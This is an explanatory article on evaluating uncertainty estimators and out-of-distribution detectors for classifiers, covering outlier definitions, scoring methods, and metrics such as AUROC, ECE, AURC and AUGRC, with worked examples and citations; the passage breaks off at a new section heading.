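# How uncertainty estimators and outlier detectors are evaluated in machine learning

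## What these components do and what can be tested

Many machine-learning systems pair the model that makes the predictions, the *base model*, with a second component that rates how much to trust each prediction. An *uncertainty estimator* gives each prediction a number for how likely it is to be wrong, or for how widely the possible answers spread. An *out-of-distribution (OOD) detector* flags inputs unlike the base model's training data. Engineers add both to prevent *silent failures*, wrong predictions that the system accepts without warning. But an estimator may assign high confidence to a wrong answer, and a detector may miss an input that the base model can't handle. Researchers therefore test these components with separate data and metrics.

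*Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2019) proposes a "supervisor" for neural networks in cars. For each camera image the base model processes, the supervisor computes a *score*, a number that should rise as the image looks less like the training data. When the score passes a *threshold*, the software stops relying on the network and switches to a "safe track", a simpler routine without machine learning that engineers can certify by conventional methods. If the base model is a classifier, the simplest score is one minus its highest class probability. For example, if the network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.97, the score is 0.03, and with a threshold of 0.5 the system accepts the prediction. If the highest probability is only 0.40, the score is 0.60 and the safe track takes over. Other systems need a different fallback.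 *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) mentions a post office that sorts letters by zip code and hands the uncertain ones to a person.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) describes the arrangement as a classifier m and a confidence function g. The system outputs m(x) if g(x) ≥ τ and otherwise filters x out. The supervisor's score rises with suspicion rather than confidence, so its negative can serve as g. Any method that produces one number per input fits this scheme, so testers can use the same test for estimators and detectors, even though separate research communities developed them.

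### Outliers, shifts and kinds of uncertainty

The designer of a test first decides which inputs the detector should flag. An *outlier* is a test input that the designer labels as outside the training distribution, and an *inlier* is one labeled as inside it. In one test case from Henriksson and colleagues, the training data are 7,629 simulated images of highway driving in sunshine. Other sunny highway images serve as inliers, and images of fog or city streets serve as outliers.

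Inputs can differ from the training data in two ways. Under *covariate shift*, they look different but the correct labels are still ones the model has learned, as when the road is foggy or a scan comes from a new hospital. Under *new-class shift*, the input belongs to a class the model never trained on. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a cat-dog classifier shown a picture of an airplane, for which neither available label is correct. Designers agree that the airplane is an outlier, but they disagree about covariate shift. Henriksson and colleagues count fog as an outlier. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a broad benchmark for image classifiers, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) count a blurry dog as an inlier because a good classifier should still output "dog". Either choice is valid, but it determines whether a detector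 gains or loses credit for reacting to bad visibility.

Outliers also differ in how far they lie from the training data. For a classifier that tells apes from bears, Jaeger and colleagues give a meerkat as a *near* outlier and a picture of a house number as a *far* one. Zhang and colleagues similarly divide outliers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, by counting other collections of everyday objects as near and digits, textures and scenery as far. They found no clear way to divide outlier sets by meaning for ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, so they sorted the sets by how badly existing detectors did on them. The result that near outliers are harder to detect on ImageNet is therefore partly a consequence of how the sets were sorted.

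A second pair of terms distinguishes uncertainty by its source. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. If a photograph shows both a desk and a lamp, a classifier that can give only one label has two defensible answers, however much data it was trained on. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data can reduce it. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, then used them to predict a value far outside the training period. An ordinary network gave an implausible value with no indication of uncertainty. With their method, the predicted value was no more plausible, but it came with a wide spread, which indicated high uncertainty.

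### How the components compute their scores

The score that needs the least computation uses what the classifier already outputs. The classifier's last layer gives one raw number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function exponentiates the logits and rescales them to sum to one. The highest resulting probability is the confidence score. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed this *softmax baseline* in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* as the method that others should beat. They also pointed out a weakness, which is that the exponential can turn a small change in the logits into a large change in the probabilities.

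Dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units at each training step. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on at prediction time, run the same input through the network many times (50 in the experiments of Jaeger and colleagues), average the outputs and use their spread as the uncertainty. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) instead train an *ensemble* of separate networks, five by default, from different random starting weights and average their class probabilities. When the networks disagree, the averaged probabilities are spread more evenly across the classes.

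Having several predictions for one input also allows a split between the two kinds of uncertainty. The measure is entropy, which is zero when one class has all the probability and one bit when two classes share it evenly:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the single predictions + remainder

The first term on the right represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the remainder represents epistemic uncertainty. If two networks both give cat and dog 50% each, the total uncertainty is one bit, all of it aleatoric. If one network gives cat 100% and the other gives dog 100%, the average prediction is still 50% each and the total is still one bit, but each network's prediction has zero entropy, so all of the uncertainty is epistemic. Researchers dispute whether scores built this way separate the two types of uncertainty in practice.

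A further family measures distance in *feature space*, that is, among the activations of the network's inner layers. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector μ_c of each training class c and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes together. For a new input with features f(x), the outlier score is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

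min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ makes a deviation count for more in directions in which the training features hardly vary.

The last family uses a model of the inputs themselves. An autoencoder compresses an image and rebuilds it, and a large rebuilding error suggests unfamiliar material. A density model assigns each input a likelihood, and the system refuses inputs whose likelihood is low. However, unfamiliar inputs can receive higher likelihoods than familiar ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a density model on CIFAR-10, which contains images of things such as dogs and trucks. The model needed 3.46 bits per dimension to encode new CIFAR-10 images but only 2.39 for photographs of house numbers, and fewer bits mean higher likelihood. A system that refuses low-likelihood inputs would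 have refused the CIFAR-10 images first. A separate density model also doesn't use the base model, so its score stays the same whichever classifier it is paired with and however often that classifier is wrong.

### Unusual input, wrong prediction, wrong probability

A tester can check whether a component detects unusual inputs, detects wrong predictions, or states accurate probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel treat the first two as separate problems. The third is called *calibration*. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that, of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. A component can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

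An unusual input may still get a correct prediction. The ape-bear classifier, for example, would probably label an ape correctly even if its breed were absent from the training data. A detector that flags the picture would be right that it is unusual, but would deprive the system of a correct answer. Training a classifier to detect outliers can also make it less accurate on unusual inputs. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with additional outlier images, to which it was trained to assign equal probabilities across all classes. Detection improved on most new-class outliers, but accuracy on covariate-shifted images fell by more than 10%.

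Conversely, a familiar input may get a wrong prediction. The classifier that Hendrycks and Gimpel trained on CIFAR-100, a harder collection with a hundred classes, misclassified 20.7% of the held-out images from that same collection. A flawless outlier detector would pass every one of them, since none is an outlier. Uncertainty scores have the opposite trouble with familiar images that are ambiguous. Li, Lu and colleagues took ImageNet photographs for which human annotators had found several valid labels and compared them with outliers. The scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6. (AUROC is the probability that a random outlier gets a higher outlier score than a random inlier, so 0.5 is chance.)

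Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, show a similar divergence between two ways of training the same CIFAR-100 network. CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another, improved the detection of handwritten digits as outliers but made the confidence score worse at detecting the classifier's own errors. They recommend using two scores, each with its own threshold, so that the system first checks whether the input belongs to the training distribution and only then whether to trust the label. Their motivating example is a fire and smoke detector, where steam and odd lighting can cause problems, as can the detector's own errors.

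A score can rank inputs well even when its values are far off as probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier for handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%, which is far too high for inputs that contain no digit. Confidence still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because most real digits received even higher values. On CIFAR-10, wrong predictions had an average confidence of 80%, but confidence still separated them from correct predictions with a *failure AUROC* of 0.93 (the AUROC for errors against correct predictions).

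AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so cubing every confidence value leaves it unchanged but can make calibration worse. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and reports 0.8 for every input is perfectly calibrated, but its score cannot rank anything. Recent methods still involve a choice between ranking and calibration. In *VOLTA* (2026), repeated passes with dropout separated CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 better than the paper's proposed method, with an AUROC of 0.84 against 0.80, but were considerably worse calibrated.

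Poor calibration is often the easiest of these faults to fix, at least on data like the training data. Guo and colleagues divide all logits by a single number, the temperature, which they fit on held-out examples. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 16.53% to 1.26% without changing any class predictions.

### What a component test requires

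The common test format goes back to Hendrycks and Gimpel. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and with showing how to evaluate detectors on existing public data sets, instead of the poor or proprietary ones often used in earlier work. Researchers train a classifier on one data set, run it on the held-out part of that set and on a different data set, and compute how well the score for each input separates the two groups. Hendrycks and Gimpel did this for images, text and speech, and the results depended heavily on the choice of outliers. Their CIFAR-10 classifier reached an AUROC of 0.95 against photographs of scenes, but a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text reached only 0.61 against weblogs, which resemble newspaper prose too closely.

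Such a comparison is fair only if the base model stays fixed. Suppose a new scoring method requires retraining the classifier, and the retrained classifier makes additional crude mistakes that are easy to detect. Failure AUROC rises because the test now contains easier failures, even though the system has become worse. Jaeger and colleagues warn of this effect and, with some exceptions, keep the classifier's architecture and training the same across the scores they compare. The exceptions are hard to avoid because methods such as ensembles change the predictions by averaging them. The tester then has to report accuracy next to the detection result or use a metric that reflects both.

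The test data must also play no part in tuning. Many detectors have adjustable settings, and Zhang and colleagues note that several earlier papers chose these settings using the test inliers and outliers, which makes results look too good. Their benchmark uses separate outliers for training, tuning and testing, and no test class appears in the other two sets. In the benchmark's first version, the outlier classes for training overlapped with those for testing, which turned detection into ordinary classification of known categories.

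A test needs labels that match what it measures. For detecting unusual inputs, the labels come from the designer's choice of data sets, and they can be wrong. Henriksson and colleagues, for example, used a set of outliers for CIFAR-10 that includes animals and vehicles of kinds CIFAR-10 also contains. For detecting wrong predictions, the tester compares each output with the true class, so the labels change whenever the base model does. Calibration is harder to test because, as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues observe, the true uncertainty is usually not available. Testers can only check whether stated confidence agrees with the frequency of correct answers over many predictions.

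Accuracy is a poor metric for a component that flags likely errors or outliers. If a classifier errs on 5% of inputs, a component that never flags anything is right 95% of the time but useless. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore used AUROC, together with a second measure that accounts for how rare the errors or outliers are. Current papers often report several results side by side. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) treats three aspects: accuracy with calibration, outlier detection, and robustness under shift. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that detection, uncertainty estimation and robust prediction have to be evaluated together, because a detector can work well even when the classifier fails on shifted inputs.

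In research papers, the target is usually to beat the softmax baseline, but a deployed system needs one closer to its purpose. Henriksson and colleagues suggest mixing outliers into the test data, counting every accepted outlier as an error, and finding the *coverage*, the share of inputs the system still answers, at which accuracy returns to the base model's original level. Some targets are unreachable. When Henriksson and colleagues applied the softmax score to a CIFAR-10 classifier, errors remained even among the inputs with the lowest outlier scores, so only rejecting every input would have removed all silent failures.

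## The metrics and what their mathematics shows

The metrics for outlier detection start from four counts. At a fixed threshold, a detector can catch an outlier (a true positive, TP) or miss it (a false negative, FN), and it can wrongly flag an inlier (a false positive, FP) or accept it (a true negative, TN). Two rates follow:

TPR = TP / (TP + FN)

FPR = FP / (FP + TN)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of outliers that the detector catches. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of inliers that it wrongly flags. The same formulas apply when the task is to detect wrong predictions, with wrong predictions in place of outliers and correct predictions in place of inliers.

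### Separating outliers from inliers

As the threshold falls, the detector flags more inputs of both kinds, so both rates rise. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold, and AUROC is the area under this curve. The area equals the pairwise probability introduced earlier, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(outlier score > inlier score) + ½ · P(the two scores are equal)

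Three outliers and four inliers, for instance, make twelve pairs. If the outlier has the higher score in nine of them and there are no ties, AUROC is 0.75. Since TPR concerns only outliers and FPR only inliers, AUROC does not depend on how common outliers are. But the person who has to act on the alarms needs to know how many of them are genuine, and that does depend on how common outliers are. The metric for this is precision:

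precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Suppose a detector catches 95% of outliers and wrongly flags 20% of inliers. If half of 10,000 inputs are outliers, it raises 4,750 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones, so precision is about 83%. If only 1% are outliers, it raises 95 correct alarms and 1,980 false ones, and precision drops to about 4.6%. AUROC is the same in both cases, because the detector is just as likely to rank a random outlier above a random inlier. For half of the alarms to be correct when 1% of inputs are outliers, the FPR would have to fall from 20% to just under 1% without the detector catching fewer outliers. A benchmark with as many outliers as inliers can therefore make a detector look usable even if nearly all of its alarms would be false where outliers are rare.

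The precision-recall curve plots precision against TPR, for which "recall" is another name. Researchers usually compute the area under it (AUPR) as average precision. They lower the threshold step by step and weight the precision at each step t by the gain in TPR:

average precision = Σₜ (TPRₜ − TPRₜ₋₁) · precisionₜ

An uninformative score has a precision equal to the share of positives at every threshold. Its AUPR is about 0.5 when half the test inputs are outliers and about 0.01 when 1% are. Unlike AUROC, AUPR therefore reflects how rare outliers are, but its values are not comparable between tests with different shares of outliers. The same problem affects failure detection, where the share of positives depends on the base model. Jaeger and colleagues point out that AUPR with errors as positives is typically highest at the start of training, when the classifier still makes many errors.

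FPR95 is the share of inliers that a detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of outliers. The detector in the example above has an FPR95 of 20%. Because FPR95 describes only one point on the ROC curve, a detector with this value could have an AUROC anywhere from 0.76 to 0.99.

Papers differ on which class they call positive, and this changes what FPR95 means. If inliers are positive, the tester sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of inliers, and FPR95 is the share of outliers it misses. The two versions can differ greatly. Suppose that 90 of 100 outliers score above all 100 inliers, and the other 10 score below them all. With outliers as positives, a threshold that catches 95 outliers must lie below every inlier, so FPR95 is 100%. With inliers as positives, a threshold that accepts 95 inliers misses only the 10 low-scoring outliers, so FPR95 is 10%. AUROC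 is 0.90 either way, provided the tester reverses the score along with the labels, but AUPR generally changes.

The same split exists in failure detection. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, count correct predictions as positive and report the FPR at a TPR of 80%. Their figure is the share of errors that the component fails to flag when it wrongly flags 20% of correct predictions. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a test of scores for image classifiers, counts errors as positive. Anyone comparing such figures across papers has to check which class each paper counts as positive.

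### Checking probabilities and prediction sets

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the n predictions into M bins by confidence, compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin B_m, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin:

ECE = Σₘ (|B_m| / n) · |accuracy(B_m) − average confidence(B_m)|

ECE depends on the number of bins, and *ShiftGuard* uses 15 of equal width. Merging bins can lower ECE but never raise it. With a single bin, ECE would be only the difference between overall accuracy and average confidence. Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel within a bin. Suppose a bin holds equal numbers of dog and cat pictures, all with a confidence of 0.85. If the classifier gets every dog right but only 70% of the cats, accuracy in the bin is 85% and the measured gap is zero, although the classifier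 is underconfident on dogs and overconfident on cats.

Bernhardt and colleagues use a simulation to show that ECE is a poor guide to how well a model's confidence detects errors. Two models make the same 10,000 predictions, whose probability p of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first model reports p as its confidence. The second reports 0.9 + 0.1p, so its confidence is never below 0.9 even though half its answers are wrong. ECE is 0.02 for the first model and 0.45 for the second. Both have a failure AUROC of 0.82, because they rank the predictions in the same order. An engineer who only wants to reject the least trustworthy fifth of inputs could use either model.

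The Brier score and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) assess the whole set of class probabilities, one prediction at a time. Let p_ic be the probability that the classifier gives to class c for input i, and let y_ic be 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Then, over N inputs:

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ Σ_c (p_ic − y_ic)²

NLL = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln(probability given to the true class of input i)

Lower is better for both the Brier score and NLL. If a classifier gives a picture of a dog 0.8 for "dog" and 0.2 for "cat", the Brier score for that picture is 0.08 and the NLL is 0.22. If it gives "dog" only 0.01, they rise to 1.96 and 4.6. If it gives "dog" one in a million, the Brier score is just under its maximum of 2, but NLL, which has no upper limit, reaches 13.8. A few extremely confident errors can therefore dominate an average NLL. *ShiftGuard* keeps NLL finite by raising any probability below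 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹⁵, which caps the NLL for one input at about 34.5.

Both measures are *proper scoring rules*, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities. For example, if an event happens 70% of the time and only the squared error for the event itself is counted, always forecasting 0.7 gives an expected error of 0.21, while always forecasting 0.9 gives 0.25. ECE lacks this property, since a classifier that reports its overall accuracy as its confidence for every input gets a perfect ECE of zero.

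A proper scoring rule depends on accuracy, ranking and calibration together, so a change in its value does not show which of them changed. Jaeger and colleagues object to using such rules for failure detection for this reason. They also note that the rules need class probabilities, which excludes scores such as a distance in feature space. An engineer can choose a threshold without calibrated scores by using held-out examples to find the cut-off that rejects 20% of them, or the one at which at most 5% of the accepted predictions are wrong.

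Some estimators express uncertainty by returning a set of labels, C(x), instead of one label with a confidence. For these, testers report two numbers together:

set coverage = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[true label of xᵢ is in C(xᵢ)]

average set size = (1/N) Σᵢ |C(xᵢ)|

Here 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Set coverage needs to be read alongside set size, because a set that lists every class always contains the right one. The best-known method for building these sets, conformal prediction, uses held-out labeled examples to choose how large the sets must be to reach a target coverage such as 90%. Its guarantee requires new inputs to come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, and it holds on average over all inputs. If one patient in ten has a particular disease, the sets could omit that disease for all of those patients and still reach 90% coverage by including the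 right diagnosis for everyone else.

### Errors that slip through

In a system that may decline to answer, the accepted errors matter most. For each threshold, the tester computes two quantities:

coverage = accepted predictions / all predictions

selective risk = accepted errors / accepted predictions

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. At full coverage, the risk is the base model's error rate. If the score ranks predictions well, the risk falls as the system rejects more of them.

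The base model limits how good this curve can get. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a score can only select among the answers the base model gives. If the model is right on a share p of inputs and the system answers a share c, the accuracy on answered inputs is at most min(1, p/c). The paper tested eight small language models on patient records, and for ultra-rare diseases the models ranked the right disease first in at most 4.6% of cases. Even a perfect score that kept only a tenth of these cases could not raise accuracy above 46%. Since no estimator can exceed this limit, it is worth computing before comparing estimators.

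AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, averages the selective risk over all coverages. For N test predictions sorted from most to least confident, *ShiftGuard* computes it as

AURC = (1/N) Σₖ Rₖ

where Rₖ is the error rate among the k most confident predictions and k runs from 1 to N.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that this is the wrong quantity to average. Selective risk is the probability of an error given that the system has accepted the prediction. A patient whose scan the system has already accepted would want to know that number. To judge the system as a whole, they use the probability that an arbitrary input leads to an accepted error, before anyone knows whether the system will accept it:

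generalized risk = accepted errors / all predictions

AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, is the rate of silent failures averaged over all coverages. It lies between 0 and ½.

The two areas differ in how much each error counts. An error at rank k raises the error rate of every group that includes it, and the smallest of these groups are at the confident end. If the most confident prediction of all is wrong, selective risk starts at 100%, then falls to 50%, 33% and so on as correct predictions join it. In generalized risk, the same error adds 1/N wherever the system accepts it. Three invented systems with ten predictions each show the effect:

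| System | Ranks of the errors (1 = most confident) | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 10 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.120 | 0.070 |
| B | 1, 10 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.100 |
| C | 4, 5, 6 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.165 |

Moving one error from rank 4 to rank 1, which turns A into B, adds 0.183 to AURC. Moving the error at rank 10 up three places instead would add only 0.038. AUGRC rises by 0.030 in either case. System C is less accurate than B and ranks its errors worse, yet its AURC is better. Traub and colleagues consider this disqualifying, because a metric should not improve when accuracy and error ranking, the two things it measures, both get worse.

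For large test sets the weights have a simple form. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, prove that AURC is an average of the losses in which each input x has the weight

−ln(1 − G(x))

where G(x) is the share of inputs with confidence no higher than that of x. An error in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.69, one at the 99th percentile 4.6, and one at the 99.9th percentile 6.9, with no upper limit. For AUGRC the weight is G(x) itself, because an input at the 99th percentile stays accepted over 99% of the coverage range. No error can then count for more than 1.

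Traub and colleagues found the same reversal in real data. On CIFAR-10, they compared the entropy from repeated passes with dropout against a "reservation" score that a network learns during training. The reservation score had a worse AURC, despite higher classifier accuracy and a higher failure AUROC. Four very confident errors, out of the classifier's 446, caused the first four peaks in its selective-risk curve. The images with the most confident errors were ambiguous or mislabeled. AURC may therefore give the most weight to errors that come from flaws in the test set.

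### What AUGRC combines

When every error counts the same, AUGRC depends only on accuracy and failure AUROC. Traub and colleagues derive the identity

AUGRC = (1 − failure AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½ (1 − acc)²

A short argument gives the same result. Averaging over all coverages is like drawing two test inputs at random and using the second's confidence as the threshold for the first. AUGRC is then the probability that the first input is an error and has higher confidence than the second. With probability (1 − acc)², both are errors, and the first has higher confidence in half of these cases. With probability acc · (1 − acc), the first is an error and the second is correct, and the error has higher confidence with probability 1 − failure AUROC. Adding the two cases gives the formula, which also matches the table above, giving 0.3125 · 0.16 + ½ · 0.04 = 0.070 for system A.

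Suppose one system has an accuracy of 0.90 and a failure AUROC of 0.90. Its AUGRC is 0.1 · 0.09 + ½ · 0.01 = 0.014. Another system has an accuracy of 0.95 but a failure AUROC of 0.80, which gives 0.2 · 0.0475 + ½ · 0.0025, or about 0.011. The second system is much worse at telling its errors from its correct answers, but it has fewer silent failures, averaged over all thresholds, because it makes half as many errors.

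The identity also determines how AUGRC weighs accuracy against failure AUROC. For small changes from the first system's position, one percentage point of accuracy lowers AUGRC as much as two points of failure AUROC. From the second system's position, it lowers AUGRC as much as almost five. The more accurate the base model is, the less a better ranking can lower AUGRC. When all errors count equally, readers can calculate AUGRC from a paper's reported accuracy and failure AUROC, so the metric adds only a particular way of weighing the two numbers. It can add more information when errors differ in size, for example when a model outlines a tumor and the loss measures how much of the outline is wrong.

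To test whether the choice of metric matters in practice, Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image data sets by AURC and by AUGRC. They repeated the ranking on 500 resampled versions of each test set to reduce the influence of chance. The top three scores changed with the metric on five of the six data sets. On the original CIFAR-10 test set, the reservation score moved from eighth place to third, and dropout entropy fell from fifth to seventh. The experiment shows that published rankings depend on the metric, but it cannot show which ranking is right. The case for AUGRC here rests on the mathematical argument, which is convincing for comparing methods in general but less so for a system that will answer only its most confident tenth of inputs. Errors at the very top of the confidence ranking are the ones that matter to that system's users, because it never accepts predictions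 from the middle. For such cases, Traub and colleagues suggest computing the area over only part of the coverage range.

Comparing the areas under two curves doesn't show whether the curves cross. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), which tests rules for deferring uncertain predictions, describes a rule that is better at coverages of 50 to 70% and worse at 80%. Such a rule can have the better area and still miss more dangerous cases in a system that runs at 80% coverage. An engineer who knows the intended coverage should compare the risks at that coverage.

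### Whether the grade should include the base model's accuracy

AURC and AUGRC both improve when the base model makes fewer errors, even if the estimator is no better at finding them. Bernhardt and colleagues regard this as a confounder and give the example of an ensemble, which is usually more accurate than a single network. The ensemble's risk-coverage curve will be lower even if the two are equally good at detecting their own errors, and a reader could wrongly credit the confidence score. On one of their data sets, microscope images of kidney cells, ensembling raised accuracy from 0.663 to 0.682. If failure AUROC had stayed at 0.80, this gain alone would have lowered AUGRC from 0.101 to 0.094.

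They therefore graded the scores on failure AUROC and the share of missed errors, not on accuracy. They compared nine kinds of confidence score on six sets of medical images, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and photographs of the retina. Network design and regularization were the same for all scores, so every network trained with dropout, even where the score did not use it. No method consistently beat the softmax baseline. The ensembles improved classification but did not consistently improve error detection. The team repeated the comparison with two other network designs, leaving out three methods that need separate training, and got the same result. Failure AUROC was above 0.75 on all six data sets, so the scores were useful, but on most data sets they still missed a large share of errors at a threshold that wrongly flagged 20% of correct predictions.

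Jaeger and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about the grade, because adding an estimator can change the base model and therefore the errors in the test. Suppose a classifier makes 100 errors in 1,000 predictions, with a failure AUROC of 0.80. A new estimator requires retraining, and the retrained classifier makes 100 additional errors, all with lower confidence than any correct prediction. If the old errors are as hard to detect as before, failure AUROC rises to 0.90. But accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.80, and AUGRC worsens from 0.023 to 0.036. Bernhardt and colleagues' metrics would improve even though users would meet more silent failures. Reporting accuracy separately exposes the problem, but does not determine how to rank a system that is better on one metric and worse on the other. Jaeger and colleagues want a single grade that includes both accuracy and failure detection, and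 in 2022 they chose AURC. Traub's group, which includes Jaeger, later replaced it with AUGRC but kept the argument for a joint grade.

The disagreement over AUGRC and failure AUROC matters only for estimators that alter the base model. If an estimator leaves the predictions alone, all the scores being compared have the same accuracy, so by the identity above both metrics rank them in the same order. When the base model changes, the two groups are answering different questions. Someone choosing a system to deploy should count every silent failure, whatever caused it, and so needs a metric that grades accuracy and error detection together. A researcher who wants to know whether a scoring method detects errors better needs to remove the effect of accuracy. Failure AUROC does not fully do this, because it still depends on how easy the particular errors are to detect. The only clean control is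 to keep the predictions fixed, which is impossible with ensembles.

Some researchers try to remove accuracy from the area instead. Under a perfect score, selective risk stays at zero until the correct predictions run out, which gives an AURC of (1 − acc) + acc · ln(acc). A random score has an AURC equal to the error rate. Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026), in *When should we trust the annotation?*, place each score between these two values:

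relative AURC = (AURC − perfect AURC) / (random AURC − perfect AURC)

On the relative AURC scale, a perfect score gets 0 and a random one gets 1. The rescaling was needed because identifying molecules from mass spectra is so hard that the main model ranked the right molecule first only 13% of the time. At that accuracy, even a perfect score has an AURC of about 0.60, which would look much worse than a result from CIFAR-10. Using the highest candidate probability as the score gave a relative AURC of 0.37, while scores based on uncertainty about the molecule's individual features stayed above 0.9, close to random.

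The rescaling makes such results readable, but it doesn't remove the heavy weight on confident errors, an objection Traub and colleagues raise against an earlier version of the same idea. They also cite evidence that subtracting the perfect AURC leaves a value that still depends on the classifier's accuracy. For AUGRC, subtracting the value for a perfect score leaves a simpler expression, (1 − failure AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc), which is the ranking error multiplied by the probability of drawing an error first and a correct prediction second.

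The usual outlier test gives a detector credit for accepting an inlier even if the base model misclassifies it. Counting those inliers as failures would shift the test away from the new classes it is meant to study, so Jaeger and colleagues propose removing them. The base model's accuracy still affects the results somewhat, because a weaker model loses more inliers from the test, which raises the share of outliers.

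### Estimating the areas from a finite test set

A test set gives only an estimate of the area on all future inputs. Zhou and colleagues studied how good the usual estimate of AURC is. In a sample of n inputs, the input with the r-th lowest confidence gets the weight

1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − r + 1)

in place of −ln(1 − G(x)). For the most confident input this sum is about 5.2 when n is 100 and 9.8 when n is 10,000, whereas the true weight has no limit. The estimate is therefore biased, but it is also consistent, meaning that it approaches the true area as the test set grows. They prove that its error shrinks at a rate of √(ln n / n), only slightly slower than the 1/√n of an ordinary average.

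AURC gives the largest weights to errors on the most confident predictions, and it estimates those weights least precisely. According to their formula, with 1,000 test inputs the squared error of the weight is on the order of 0.001 for an input in the middle of the confidence ranking and 0.5 for one at the 99.9th percentile. They also divided test sets of photographs and product reviews into batches of 8 to 1,024 and compared each batch's estimate with the AURC of the full set. The usual estimator came closer to the full-set value as the batches grew. SELE, which other researchers had proposed as an approximation that is easier to optimize, stayed too low, and doubling it usually gave a value that was too high.

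*Conservative Decisions with Risk Scores* (2025) also warns of convergence problems as coverage approaches zero, where only a few predictions determine the risk. In its simulations, AURC varied more from run to run when the models had less training data.

Software implementations of the same metric can also give different results. Many scores assign the same value, often exactly 1, to many inputs, so any threshold must accept or reject those inputs together. Jaeger and colleagues found that one public implementation nevertheless treated tied inputs as separate decisions, so their arbitrary order in the file affected the result. Another let the risk drop to zero beyond the last point of the curve, which favored methods that assign the top confidence to many inputs. *ShiftGuard* avoids the first problem by averaging over all possible orders of the tied inputs.

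Researchers also compute the area over different ranges of coverage or combine results differently. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce a comparison of scores for language models' step-by-step answers, but the original paper did not state the range of coverage it had used. At 63% accuracy on the 300 problems, a perfect ranking would score about 0.01 if the area stopped at 73.7% coverage, but the original gave 0.068 as the perfect value. The reproduction had to compute the area both ways, and in its main comparison one score was ahead in six settings and behind in two either way. In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), the networks come from five rounds of cross-validation, each with its own calibration temperature. Pooling all five sets of predictions before ranking them can give a noticeably different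 AURC from averaging the five separate values, because confidence values from different rounds are not on the same scale. AURCs from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers state how they handled ties, range and pooling.

Comparing two scores by area also takes far more labeled data than comparing two classifiers by accuracy. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, gives a minimal case in which two candidates make the same predictions on two inputs but rank them in opposite orders. Their accuracy is equal whatever the true labels are, but if exactly one prediction is wrong, the candidate that ranked it lower has the better AUGRC, and identifying that candidate requires the labels. In 108 comparisons on nine data sets, labeling only the inputs on which the candidates' predictions differed was always enough to determine which was more accurate, but never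 enough to determine which had the better AUGRC.

Kuboyama then used pretrained image classifiers to measure how many of a test set's 10,000 labels must be read to be certain which of several confidence scores has the lowest AUGRC on that set. It took between 68% and 91% of the labels, or 50% to 67% when any score within 0.0005 of the best was accepted. Both ranges are for a result that is certain to hold on one fixed test set, whatever the unread labels are, so a statistical estimate with some risk of error could need fewer labels. In medicine, where each label may take a specialist's time, the choice of metric therefore also affects how much of that time the test requires.

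## Experiments with outliers chosen in advance

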